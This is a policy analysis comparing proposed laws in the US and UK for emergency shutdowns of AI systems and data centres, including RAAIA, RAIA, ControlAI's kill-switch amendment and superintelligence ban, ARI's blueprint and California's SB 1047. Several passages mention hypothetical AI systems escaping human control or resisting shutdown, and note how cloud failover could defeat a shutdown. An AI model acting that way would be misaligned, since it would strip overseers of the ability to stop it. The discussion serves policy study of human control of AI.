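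Another paragraph in the rulemaking section would affect emergency orders more directly. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court refuses to let an agency make a decision of vast economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Closing down an industry would probably qualify. RAAIA states that Congress intends the agency to use "any and all of the methods described in this Act", which include emergency powers. The government would cite this sentence if a company argued that Congress could not have meant to allow a general moratorium. Mowshowitz thought the wording should make readers uncomfortable, but he doubted that Congress could keep up with AI well enough to make the detailed decisions itself.

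A severability clause governs what happens to the rest of a law when a court strikes down part of it. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, read RAAIA's version as almost literally claiming that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". The clause begins with a warning that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. If courts found part of the Act unconstitutional, the rest would remain in force unless that would be counterproductive for safety. If striking a part would leave the Act ineffective, the courts should rewrite it to protect the public "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution".

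Those last words refute Mittelsteadt's reading, since the drafters accepted the Constitution as the limit. Mowshowitz also disliked the clause at first, but then decided it was good law that needed some rewording. The problem is that the clause asks judges to amend the Act. Federal courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes because they regard that as Congress's job, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that the American system does not permit it by default.

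Unlike the clauses on new rules, this one also covers the emergency powers. If a court found that the government could not seize weights without a prompt hearing, the clause would encourage the judge to add a hearing requirement and keep the seizure power. A judge who chose not to do so would have to narrow the power by interpretation or strike it down, possibly during an emergency.

### Emergencies as a pretext

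Mowshowitz shared a long-standing objection to emergency powers. "I hate the idea of states of emergency," he wrote, and he accepted that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create one. He supported the clause anyway, and asked its critics what they want a President to do after concluding that an AI system is an imminent and dire threat to national security. Asking Congress to pass a law could take too long, and he thought it "rather insane" for the President to have no power to stop the project. If the government was going to act in any case, he preferred that it do so under an explicit emergency-powers law. One of his readers imagined the government firing missiles into Google's data centres and arguing about the legality afterwards.

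Mowshowitz also argued that the President already has this power in practice, and an episode in June 2026 supports him. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the Mythos and Fable models of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and the public lost access to them. The Department could apply these controls, which are meant to keep goods and technology away from foreign buyers, without anything like RAAIA's declaration of an AI emergency. The episode is a reason to write an emergency clause with a trigger and an end date. But it also supports the critics' case, because a new clause would not necessarily replace the old tools, and a President could choose whichever had the weaker limits.

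Mowshowitz relied on regular elections as the democratic check. They are a weak check on an order that might last two months, and an even weaker one on a President who cannot run again.

Green-Lowe made a more practical case in 2025. Without a law, he argued, officials might lose time working out what they could legally do, or might overreact and nationalise all advanced AI over a marginal threat. He thought a plan written in advance would make a measured response more likely. He admitted that it would not help with dangers that grew slowly enough for Congress to pass an ordinary law, or with those that moved too fast for any government to respond. The power was for cases in between, in which a rogue system or reckless developer would need a few days or weeks to cause the most harm.

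This argument supports having an emergency law more than it supports RAAIA's version. RAAIA would let officials do anything from requiring extra precautions to closing the whole industry and, once the President had declared an emergency, take any other step the Administrator considered necessary. Nothing in the published extracts requires them to try the milder measures first, so an official inclined to overreact would have wide latitude to do so.

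Mowshowitz conceded problems with several other parts of the bill. He thought the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold too low and the liability rules probably too harsh. He also wanted Congress to give the new agency more guidance. He conceded no specific problem with the emergency clause, but said he would love to hear of a better alternative.

Another critic, Jeremiah Johnson, said the bill was so incompetent that it would damage the cause of regulation. To test this, Mowshowitz gave it to an acquaintance who works on political causes unrelated to AI, without revealing his own opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1", but thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency instead of using an existing one. One anonymous reader is weak evidence, and the faulty cross-references slightly weaken the claim that the bill was professionally drafted. The advice about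 the agency still deserves attention, because a new agency would take time to hire people who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm.

### Objections from people who wanted more

Robins, the reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, would have been thrilled to see something like RAAIA pass, but his main complaint was that it depended heavily on senior officials "very much embracing the spirit of the assignment". Much of the bill would have little effect until the agency had done further research and written more rules. Mowshowitz agreed that the bill did nothing to work around an unwilling agency.

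The problem is acute for an emergency power, because the drafters could not ensure that an official with the authority to halt a training run would be willing to use it. A President who thought the dangers of AI were imaginary could appoint an Administrator who agreed, and the clause would go unused. The deputy with standing to contest the Administrator's decisions might help, but would have to persuade a judge while the training run continued.

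Robins accepted that officials might overreach under such a law, but he doubted that anyone could write one that would adapt to so many unknowns without giving them broad powers. He even thought some of the penalties were too light. Chilson worried that a zealous official could abuse officials' discretion under the law, while Robins worried that an indifferent one could fail to use it.

Mowshowitz had a related complaint about the permit process. A rejected company could appeal more than once, while nobody would have the same chances to overturn an approval. Criminal law gives defendants extra protection because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Mowshowitz thought the worse mistake here was letting someone train or release a dangerous model, and that the bill therefore protected the wrong side. The complaint would also apply to emergency orders if companies could use the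 same appeals against them, although a company that has lost its business without a hearing has a much stronger claim to an appeal than one waiting for a permit.

Another reader of Mowshowitz's review objected that the drafters had written as if America were the only country with computers. If the United States stopped, developers elsewhere could still build the dangerous system. This reader wanted the bill to include a plan for diplomacy. A second reader thought other countries would copy American rules, but the first doubted that countries hostile to the United States would.

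The bill does little to address this point. When deciding whether to permit deployment, the agency would consider the developer's plan to prevent the model from being used or reverse engineered in places without adequate AI safety laws. That might slow the spread of American models, but it would not stop anyone from training their own.

In 2025, Green-Lowe addressed the worry about China. He favoured binding international agreements and thought they would be easier to negotiate if the United States showed it took the danger seriously. He also argued that China's progress owed much to reverse-engineering American work, so better security at American companies could make up for the time they lost to safety checks. He thought a three-week delay to finish testing a model was very unlikely to decide the race.

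That is a reasonable defence of testing, but it does not answer the objection to a halt, which under RAAIA could keep every American developer idle for more than a year. A short order against one company would do the country little harm if the danger lay in that company's flawed model. But if the danger lay in a technique that anyone could use, a long American moratorium would protect people only if other governments imposed one too.

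### The 2025 bill

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released its rewritten bill, RAIA, on 29 April 2025. It would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, and those who made narrow AI with limited applications. RAAIA would impose duties from 10²⁴ FLOP. That much training would cost about $560,000 on chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, assuming they rent for $2 an hour. The new threshold was therefore well over a thousand times higher. The two measures are not strictly comparable, however, because the Center's announcement does not specify whether the $1 billion covers one model or all of a developer's training.

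Very few companies would have met the new threshold at the time, which addresses much of the complaint about reach. But the threshold would not cover a developer who builds an equally dangerous model more cheaply. It might change, since Green-Lowe has said that the Center's model legislation lets the executive branch update technical details as the technology advances.

The exemption for narrow AI would settle the argument about weather models in their developers' favour, but Robins had already warned in 2024 about systems that are narrow only in purpose. He suggested that a model built to predict supply and demand might do best by learning to forecast the whole world, and so acquire broad abilities.

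RAIA would also rely more on private experts to check models. Under the 2024 bill, panels of judges appointed by the agency would decide on permits. Under RAIA, a developer would first need independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before granting a deployment permit.

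The announcement describes the emergency clause in one sentence, as "specific procedures for government intervention in the event of an AI emergency", with compensation for innocent parties. Set against the five questions for a drafter, the comparison with RAAIA is uneven:

| Question | RAAIA (2024) | RAIA (2025), as the Center and Green-Lowe described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop? | The Administrator at first, then the President | "Government"; the announcement names no official |
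| On what trigger? | An imminent major security risk | A system in the process of causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control |
| What could be stopped? | Frontier AI work at one company or all of them | The law covers only the largest general-purpose systems; the announcement lists no emergency measures |
| For how long? | Two or six months without the President, then up to a year without Congress | No limit mentioned |
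| Who reviews the order? | The general law on challenging agencies, at least | No court or procedure mentioned |

The clearest difference between RAAIA and the 2025 bill is what triggers a halt. Under RAAIA, an imminent risk would be enough, so officials could plausibly stop a dangerous model before its developer had finished it. In his spring 2025 summary of the newer bill, which may be looser than the clause itself, Green-Lowe said the government could act when it noticed that a system was already causing catastrophic harm or getting out of control. Under that trigger, officials might have to wait until somebody was using the model to do harm, or refuse the deployment permit and hope that nobody stole the weights.

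The other notable feature is compensation, which the Center for AI Policy did not mention when announcing the 2024 bill. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but courts have often refused compensation when officials destroyed property to avert a disaster. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed oil companies nothing for depots in Manila that the army had blown up to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A company whose chips or weights the government destroyed in an AI emergency could also be denied compensation, so a statutory right to it would be valuable.

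Compensation would also soften the objection that a company can win in court and still not recover the weeks of business it lost. Officials would have a reason to prefer a narrow order, since a broad one would cost the government more, but an official worried about the expense might wait too long to order a halt. Much depends on who counts as innocent. A hospital that loses a service because its supplier broke the law seems an easy case, but it is harder to decide about a developer whose model looked dangerous in testing and turned out to be harmless.

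The Center for AI Policy did not present these changes as a response to critics. Its announcement described RAIA as a balanced framework that would let innovation flourish. Green-Lowe said the Center had updated the bill to make it more Republican-friendly, with more reliance on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. Republicans had won control of both houses of Congress the previous November. He also described the emergency powers as "carefully limited", but did not say the old ones had been too broad.

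Neither bill appears to have found a sponsor in Congress. Chilson noted in 2024 that RAAIA had none, and the Center for AI Policy named none for RAIA when it offered the text to congressional offices in 2025. Green-Lowe acknowledged that donors might wonder why no powerful member had taken up the Center's proposals. He replied that Congress sets its own timetable, and that he wanted a solid plan ready if a disaster or a mass movement persuaded it to act. Three offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own AI bills, though none of those bills passed.

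When the Center for AI Policy ran out of money, it stopped most of its work but kept a service through which Green-Lowe and volunteer experts give free, confidential comments on draft laws.

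## How would ControlAI's British proposals shut down AI systems or data centres?

The Center for AI Policy aimed its emergency orders mainly at developers, whereas London-based ControlAI wants a British minister to be able to order whole data centres switched off. ControlAI has also drafted a bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. That bill relies on criminal penalties, and published descriptions of it mention no power to order an immediate stop. The government opposes both proposals.

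### From a world body to a British minister

*Taking Control* (2023), which ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote with Akash Wasil, proposed a kill switch. It called on governments to create an international institution to oversee and carry out the most advanced AI research, and to cap the computing power that anyone else could use for training. The institution would also maintain the means to quickly halt a model's development or use if a risk became imminent.

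*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024, gave national governments more to do at the start. They would forbid superintelligence for 20 years, license the training of powerful models, and ban some AI abilities that might lead to superintelligence, such as breaking out of a controlled environment.

ControlAI's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains the kill switch, and its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill contains the ban. A national kill switch needs the consent of only one parliament, but a British minister can cut the power only to machines in Britain. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models.

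### What the amendment would allow

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a government bill that would update the rules protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Sobel's amendment provides that regulations "may confer on the Secretary of State powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. The Secretary of State, a senior government minister, would not gain these powers until ministers made the regulations, and the word "may" leaves them free not to. A government that disliked the idea could accept the amendment and then do little more than send Parliament the report on AI emergencies that the amendment requires every six months.

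If ministers did make the regulations, the Secretary of State could use these "last-resort powers" only in an "AI security or operational emergency". That requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a "security or operational compromise", such as a break-in or a breakdown, in at least one of the computer networks the bill is meant to protect.
- An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it.
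- The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The AI system does not have to act on its own, because the definition covers "autonomous or non-autonomous means". For example, the minister could act if criminals used a chatbot to write the code for an attack on the electricity grid. The system also does not have to be a frontier model. The amendment sets no FLOP threshold and defines an AI system broadly enough to include a program that forecasts electricity demand. It would therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, which most of the American drafts would not.

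The trigger is much narrower in other ways. RAAIA would let officials act on an imminent risk, whereas Sobel's amendment requires a compromise that already exists and affects a network. If a model gave amateurs workable instructions for making a pathogen but networks kept running normally, the minister could not use the power, even though thousands of people might be in danger.

The amendment probably wouldn't cover a model still in training either. It counts a system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or the providers of essential services, have access to it. If a developer were privately testing a dangerous system in a British data centre, the minister would have to wait until its release to act.

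ControlAI emphasises that the amendment defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law. The wording covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". It appears only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly reports and does not affect when the minister may order a shutdown. It is also hardly a definition, since it describes a category of dangerous systems "including" those that people call superintelligent.

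### No end date, and an odd route to court

The amendment sets no time limit on a shutdown. Regulations would have to set out "post-mortem processes" for an operator to complete before reopening, including a report on the incident and measures to prevent a repeat. This might take a week after a flood in a server hall, but it could take months if nobody understood why an AI system had behaved as it did, because the operator might not know which measures would be enough.

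The minister would have to send both Houses of Parliament a report on the order, with reasons, within seven days, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each. Parliament would have no vote on the order. A hostile debate could embarrass a minister into backing down, but it would not legally end the shutdown.

An operator would commit an offence by failing to meet the requirements in the regulations, which would cover equipment, secure communication channels, emergency drills and the post-mortem. The amendment does not make it an offence to disobey the shutdown direction itself, although the regulations could presumably do so. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed an offence or was about to, the regulations could let officials themselves close the premises and turn off the systems. The operator would not have to receive written reasons, or notice of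 its right to apply to the High Court, until then. The court could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

An operator that obeyed the first direction would have no such right under the amendment. It could still seek judicial review, the ordinary procedure for testing whether a minister has acted lawfully, but courts rarely award damages in such cases. A company that cooperated could therefore have a weaker remedy than one that resisted, which looks like an oversight.

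Clement-Jones's version for the House of Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), corrects some of these weaknesses. It extends the duties to "AI providers", the companies that offer AI systems on a substantial scale, so the minister would not have to go through a building's owner. It sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for breaking the regulations, whereas RAAIA's sentences for defying an emergency order start at ten years.

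The Lords version also changes the trigger, so that the emergency could come from any system "operating from data centres", even one its developer had never released. If a model broke into a hospital network during private testing, the minister could close the data centre. The trigger would still require a compromise, so the power would still not cover the pathogen example.

The redrafting introduced a numbering error. A new subsection on prison terms moved the later ones down by one, but the references to them still use the old numbers. As printed, the duty to give reasons and explain the right to go to court applies when the minister uses powers under the sentencing subsection, which contains no powers. A judge would probably see what the drafters meant, but an operator who had just lost a building should not have to depend on that.

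### Switching off a building instead of a model

An order to a developer works only if the developer is willing and able to carry it out. The developer may be in California, may dispute the facts, or may have lost control of its system. A data centre operator can cut the power without understanding the model, having its password or asking its developer. This is the best argument for ControlAI's approach, and it is strongest when the model has been stolen.

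Shutting down a data centre to stop an AI system would also stop everything else running there. Many operators rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines, so one hall might contain a bank's payment system, a hospital's records and a shop's website. Sobel himself told MPs that almost all digital activity relies on data centres, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In the same debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft had 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Closing one of their larger sites could interrupt government services and, in a bad case, might itself cause the "large-scale disruption" that the minister was trying to prevent.

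The amendment also lets the minister order the shutdown of only an AI system, leaving the rest of the data centre running. That is clearly preferable if the operator can do it, but a landlord that only supplies the space may not know which of its customers' machines are running the model, and may have no access to them. The text does not require the minister to try the narrower order first, or limit the power to the data centre where the dangerous system is running, although a court might well think it disproportionate to close any other.

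Closing one building may also fail to stop the system. Cloud companies design their services to move to another site when one goes down, so a model could be running in Dublin minutes after a London data centre lost power. The minister would need to know where the copies were and close all the British sites running them at the same time, but would have no power to close the one in Dublin.

These practical difficulties help explain why so much of the amendment is about preparation. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the mains supply fails, so an official can't shut one down just by having the electricity company disconnect it. Somebody inside has to know which systems to turn off and in what order, and has to be sure that the minister's message is genuine. The compulsory equipment, secure channels and drills would deal with this in advance, and would also cover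 data centres used for training. An operator that had practised would also be better prepared to shut down without a minister's order.

The industry's trade press accepted the aim of the proposals but did not always accept the remedy. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for financial technology firms, found the political motive clear but, as its title indicates, considered a kill switch difficult to achieve. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the view that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. Onwurah reminded MPs of the American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Those restrictions had cut off British users, whereas no British minister could shut down an American data centre.

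### The ban on superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom and would monitor and restrict its "precursors". It would also require the government to seek an international agreement aimed at a worldwide ban.

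The bill would cover systems that could seriously damage the country's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to the definition quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Breaking the ban would be a crime and could lead to large fines or imprisonment.

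This is a standing ban, so a company that obeyed it would never build the kind of system the kill switch is meant to shut down. A company that ignored it would face the police and the courts, but a prosecution usually takes months or years. The government could seek an injunction to stop the work sooner, but that is a general legal remedy and a judge would have to grant it. Neither ControlAI nor Pinsent Masons mentions a power for a minister to halt a suspicious training run immediately.

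The definition makes that gap more serious because it concerns what a finished system could do, which nobody can be certain of while the system is still in training. By the time tests show that it can render human authorities ineffective, prosecution may be of little use. The restrictions on precursors are presumably meant to solve this by making earlier and more recognisable steps unlawful. Their effect would depend heavily on how precisely the law defined "precursor". A definition that covered any AI that helps to improve other AI would include a great deal of ordinary work at the leading companies.

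Even with both texts in force, the minister could not use the last-resort powers to stop a company from secretly training a forbidden system in Britain if the system had not yet harmed any network, although the company would be breaking the law.

Sobel told the Commons that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If that is right, a ban is much safer than an off-switch, because a system capable of resisting shutdown might act before the minister could use the switch. The objection is that Britain would be banning something nobody there was close to building. ControlAI answers that the domestic ban is a first step towards an international agreement.

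Private members' bills like this one rarely become law. Individual MPs introduce them, and the government, which controls most of the Commons timetable, leaves them only a few Fridays in each session. The bills near the front of the queue take most of that time, and opponents can often defeat the others by talking until the sitting ends. Sobel's speech introducing his bill suggests that he used the "ten-minute rule", which gives an MP a short slot to make a case but no guaranteed time for debate afterwards. Private members' bills that pass usually have government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day of the speech that the government would not support this one, though ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

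A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. That is many more than the amendment's eleven supporters, but still a small fraction of the 650 MPs and several hundred peers. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Pinsent Masons mentions a TIME report that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate, but considers the bill unlikely to progress under the Trump administration and a Republican Congress.

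### Why the government refused the kill switch

MPs debated Sobel's kill switch amendment on 16 June 2026 but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes that day on three other amendments, each of which the Commons rejected by at least 84 votes. MPs would very likely have rejected the kill switch too. The bill passed its last Commons stage that evening and went to the Lords, where Clement-Jones took up the kill switch and called it a "vital safety net".

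On 11 September, the Cabinet Office responded that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), which relays a BBC report, gives the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere or someone abroad developed another. Hale's headline makes the same point, describing Britain as "steamrolled" by superintelligences from the United States.

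Although this is a strong argument against relying on a British kill switch for protection from superintelligence, it gives little reason to reject the power altogether. If an AI system running in Slough is disrupting hospitals in Leeds, turning it off helps, whatever is happening in California. Sobel's trigger concerns attacks and failures affecting British networks, and at least some of those would involve machines in Britain. But he and ControlAI invited the government's answer by presenting the amendment as a defence against superintelligent AI that could "rival a nuclear strike", when the text is mainly about cyber incidents.

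### Could ministers already do it?

The government's reason in September was that a shutdown would not work, which is different from saying that ministers already had the power to order one. Sobel says ministers lack that power. He told MPs on 2 June that the country "does not have the sovereign capability to pull the plug", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He is probably right about the practical capability, but less likely to be right about the law.

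The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property and prohibiting specified activities. These powers would surely cover closing a data centre. Ministers can make the regulations before an emergency starts if it is about to occur, so they could in principle act sooner than under Sobel's amendment. They could also act against the pathogen model, which his amendment would not cover.

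The Act has tighter limits, too. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law might not be enough. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or sooner unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them. Sobel's amendment has no expiry and requires no parliamentary vote. These differences give anyone worried about ministers misusing a kill switch some reason to prefer the Act.

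However, the 2004 Act does not require operators to install shutdown equipment or practise using it, and ministers would have to write their regulations during the crisis. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly they would work. Sobel's amendment therefore adds most to existing law through its drills and secure channels.

Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated organisations, which would include data centre operators, to protect national security. When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, it said it might, for example, require an organisation to isolate a high-risk system. An order to disconnect a dangerous AI system looks similar. It is less clear whether ministers could use Part 4 to close an entire data centre.

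Parliament might not see such a direction. In February a minister assured MPs that even sensitive directions would receive some form of parliamentary scrutiny. A later letter said that the government would normally give Parliament copies but might use "alternative options for scrutiny" where national security prevented that, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). The seven-day reporting rule in Sobel's amendment has no exception for secrets.

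### The government's own clause

By October the government was struggling to decide how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Telecompaper reported that the government planned to follow its 19 October amendment to the cyber bill with detailed rules and consultation. Smith, a critic, thinks the amendment would go far beyond helping officials learn from AI incidents, because it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse.

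She says the law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model. She objects that Parliament would have little time to examine such a broad power, and that regulation already slows British access to new models. She cites research that found 7% of releases were delayed or refused in Britain, compared with the United States.

The government argued against the kill switch on the grounds that Britain could do little about AI systems abroad. If Smith is right about the clause's reach, it seems to conflict with that argument, but the two positions can be reconciled. A foreign company that wants British customers has a reason to allow an inspection before an accident, whereas a shutdown order after one would not affect its data centres overseas.

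Burnham used stronger language on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). ControlAI has campaigned for an international agreement since 2023, but it wants one that bans superintelligence outright.

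## Which proposals make a halt depend on a court?

Under RAAIA and Sobel's amendment, the government could halt an AI system without going to court, and the company would have to go to court to challenge the halt. Three other proposals would require the government to go to court. ARI's blueprint of August 2026 would let an official act first, but a judge would have to approve any lasting halt. California's SB 1047 and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would both require a judge's order before any halt, but the judge would approach the question very differently under each.

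### ARI's 72-hour order

Government examiners would inspect developers regularly, and ARI wants the examiners to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the developer's own safety plan addresses. Such a report could be the basis for an emergency order. Only senior officials whose positions the statute names could issue the order, with advice from technical staff.

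The order could stop a developer from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. It could also require specific safeguards or the recall of a model already in service. Internal use matters because a developer may run its most capable model in-house for months before selling it, and ARI cites evidence that dangerous abilities can appear during that time.

An official's order issued at 6 p.m. on a Friday takes effect immediately and lapses at 6 p.m. on Monday unless the government has asked a court to extend it. If the government files in time, the order stays in force while the court hears the case on a fast timetable, but it lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court must find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer can then appeal in the ordinary way.

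The 72 hours therefore limit how long the government can wait before going to court, but a mistaken halt can last longer. If Congress set the fixed period at two weeks from the government's request, an order that the judge eventually found baseless could stop a company for up to 17 days. The automatic lapse also creates a risk for the public, because a justified halt would end if the judge took too long to understand the evidence.

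In American law, "substantial evidence" is a weaker standard than the phrase suggests. Courts apply it when they review an agency's findings of fact, and the Supreme Court has defined it as what "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support a conclusion. A judge can think an official was probably wrong and still find substantial evidence for the official's view. If Congress copied ARI's phrase into a statute without redefining it, the government would win many of the cases in which experts disagreed.

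The official and the court would also apply slightly different tests. ARI would allow a recall if a model "risks causing or has caused severe harms", whereas the court would look for harm that is present or imminent. A recall over a disaster that had already ended, or over a risk some months away, might take effect but fail in court soon after.

ARI describes the blueprint as a statement of its legislative intent and says its support for any bill will depend on the exact wording. It leaves several blanks for the drafters:

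- the length of the fixed period, and which court would hear the case
- which officials could act
- what counts as severe harm
- the penalty for defying an order
- whether the company could go to court itself during the first 72 hours
- whether the government could keep a halt going while it appealed against a defeat
- whether an official could issue a second order as soon as the first one lapsed

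The most serious omission is the lack of a ban on repeat orders. Without one, an official could renew a 72-hour halt every three days without ever going before a judge. One sentence in a bill would prevent this, for instance by requiring new evidence for a new order.

ARI expects officials to use the emergency power rarely, because every developer's safety plan would have to state the conditions for stopping work. If people disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further development or deployment until they settled the dispute. This rule could stop more work than the emergency power, because a technical dispute might last months and ARI applies neither the 72-hour limit nor the court's test to it. ARI also does not specify whose objection would be enough to start a dispute.

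### The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. It gave no official the power to order a halt, so the state would have had to ask a court to intervene if a developer refused to shut a model down.

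The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled.

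The developer would also have had to write a safety plan detailing when it would carry out a full shutdown, publish the plan with sensitive parts removed, and give those parts to the state's Attorney General on request. When carrying out a shutdown, it would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, since a power company or hospital might by then depend on the model.

Operators of very large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to be able to cut off whatever that customer was using to train or run models. The bill defined a cluster as machines with a combined capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵. A cluster of that size could reach the training threshold in under 12 days.

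The final text required operators only to have a kill switch, and did not tell them when to use it. Chilson, writing in Reason, fairly called this duty a "kill switch", but the text did not say the switch was for use "if anything goes wrong".

A court would have become involved when a developer refused to act. The Attorney General could have sued over any violation of the Act and asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The most important violation was releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, despite an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

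Stopping a training run would have been harder. The ban on unreasonable risk applied to use and release, so the Attorney General would usually have needed to find a fault in the developer's precautions, such as a missing safety plan or no working way to shut the model down. A careful developer might have broken no rule even if the model it was training looked dangerous.

Injunctions can be quick. In an urgent case, a California judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing from the other side, and normally holds a fuller hearing within about three weeks. The state would also have had an advantage in court. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 California Supreme Court decision, a government enforcing a law that expressly provides for injunctions first has to show that it will probably win. The judge then presumes that the potential harm to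 the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

The state might have lost more time learning of the danger than going to court. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model doing something dangerous that no user had asked for. The bill provided for yearly outside audits, but not for government examiners who might notice a problem first.

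In August 2024, legislators limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final text capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the model's training computation. Legislators kept the injunction, which did not require anyone to have suffered harm. In a letter the previous month, Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm occurred.

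Chilson also wrote that SB 1047 would give the Governor "additional emergency authorities", which overstates what the early versions contained. The bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. The Division would have issued guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency, and appointed a committee to advise the Governor on when to proclaim one and how to respond.

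Advice of this kind would have made it easier for a Governor to act, but it would not have added to the Governor's legal powers, which were already broad. California's Emergency Services Act lets a Governor who has proclaimed an emergency commandeer private property if the state pays for it, and that property could presumably include a data centre.

In mid-2024, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed putting the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models. In August, legislators removed both the Division and the Governor's advisory committee from the bill but kept the board, mainly to approve regulations. The version that passed gave the Governor no role in an AI emergency.

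### Models that a developer cannot switch off

The bill's early definition of a full shutdown covered all copies of a model, and all models derived from it, on computers in the custody or control of "a person", without making clear which person. Read broadly, it would have required a company that published a model's weights to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. Since that is impossible, open-source developers feared that the bill would in effect forbid them to publish large models.

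Wiener amended the definition that summer, and the final text covered only models and modified versions "controlled by a developer". By August 2024, the shutdown duty did not apply to downloaded copies. That month, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued in Fortune that a compulsory kill switch would discourage people from building on open models, for fear that someone might delete the programs they relied on.

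Li's broader worry about open models was a stronger objection to the rule on releases. The bill would have barred a developer from publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version of it, would cause critical harm. A company considering publication would therefore have had to think about what strangers might do with the weights, and a cautious one might have kept them private. The bill limited this responsibility. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model and taken on a developer's duties for it.

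The amendment made it possible to obey the shutdown duty, but it left out the models that are hardest to contain. If criminals ran a published model on a large rented cluster, the cluster's operator would have had the means to cut them off. But the Attorney General could sue only over a violation of the Act, so it would have been hard to compel an operator that had installed the switch but declined to use it.

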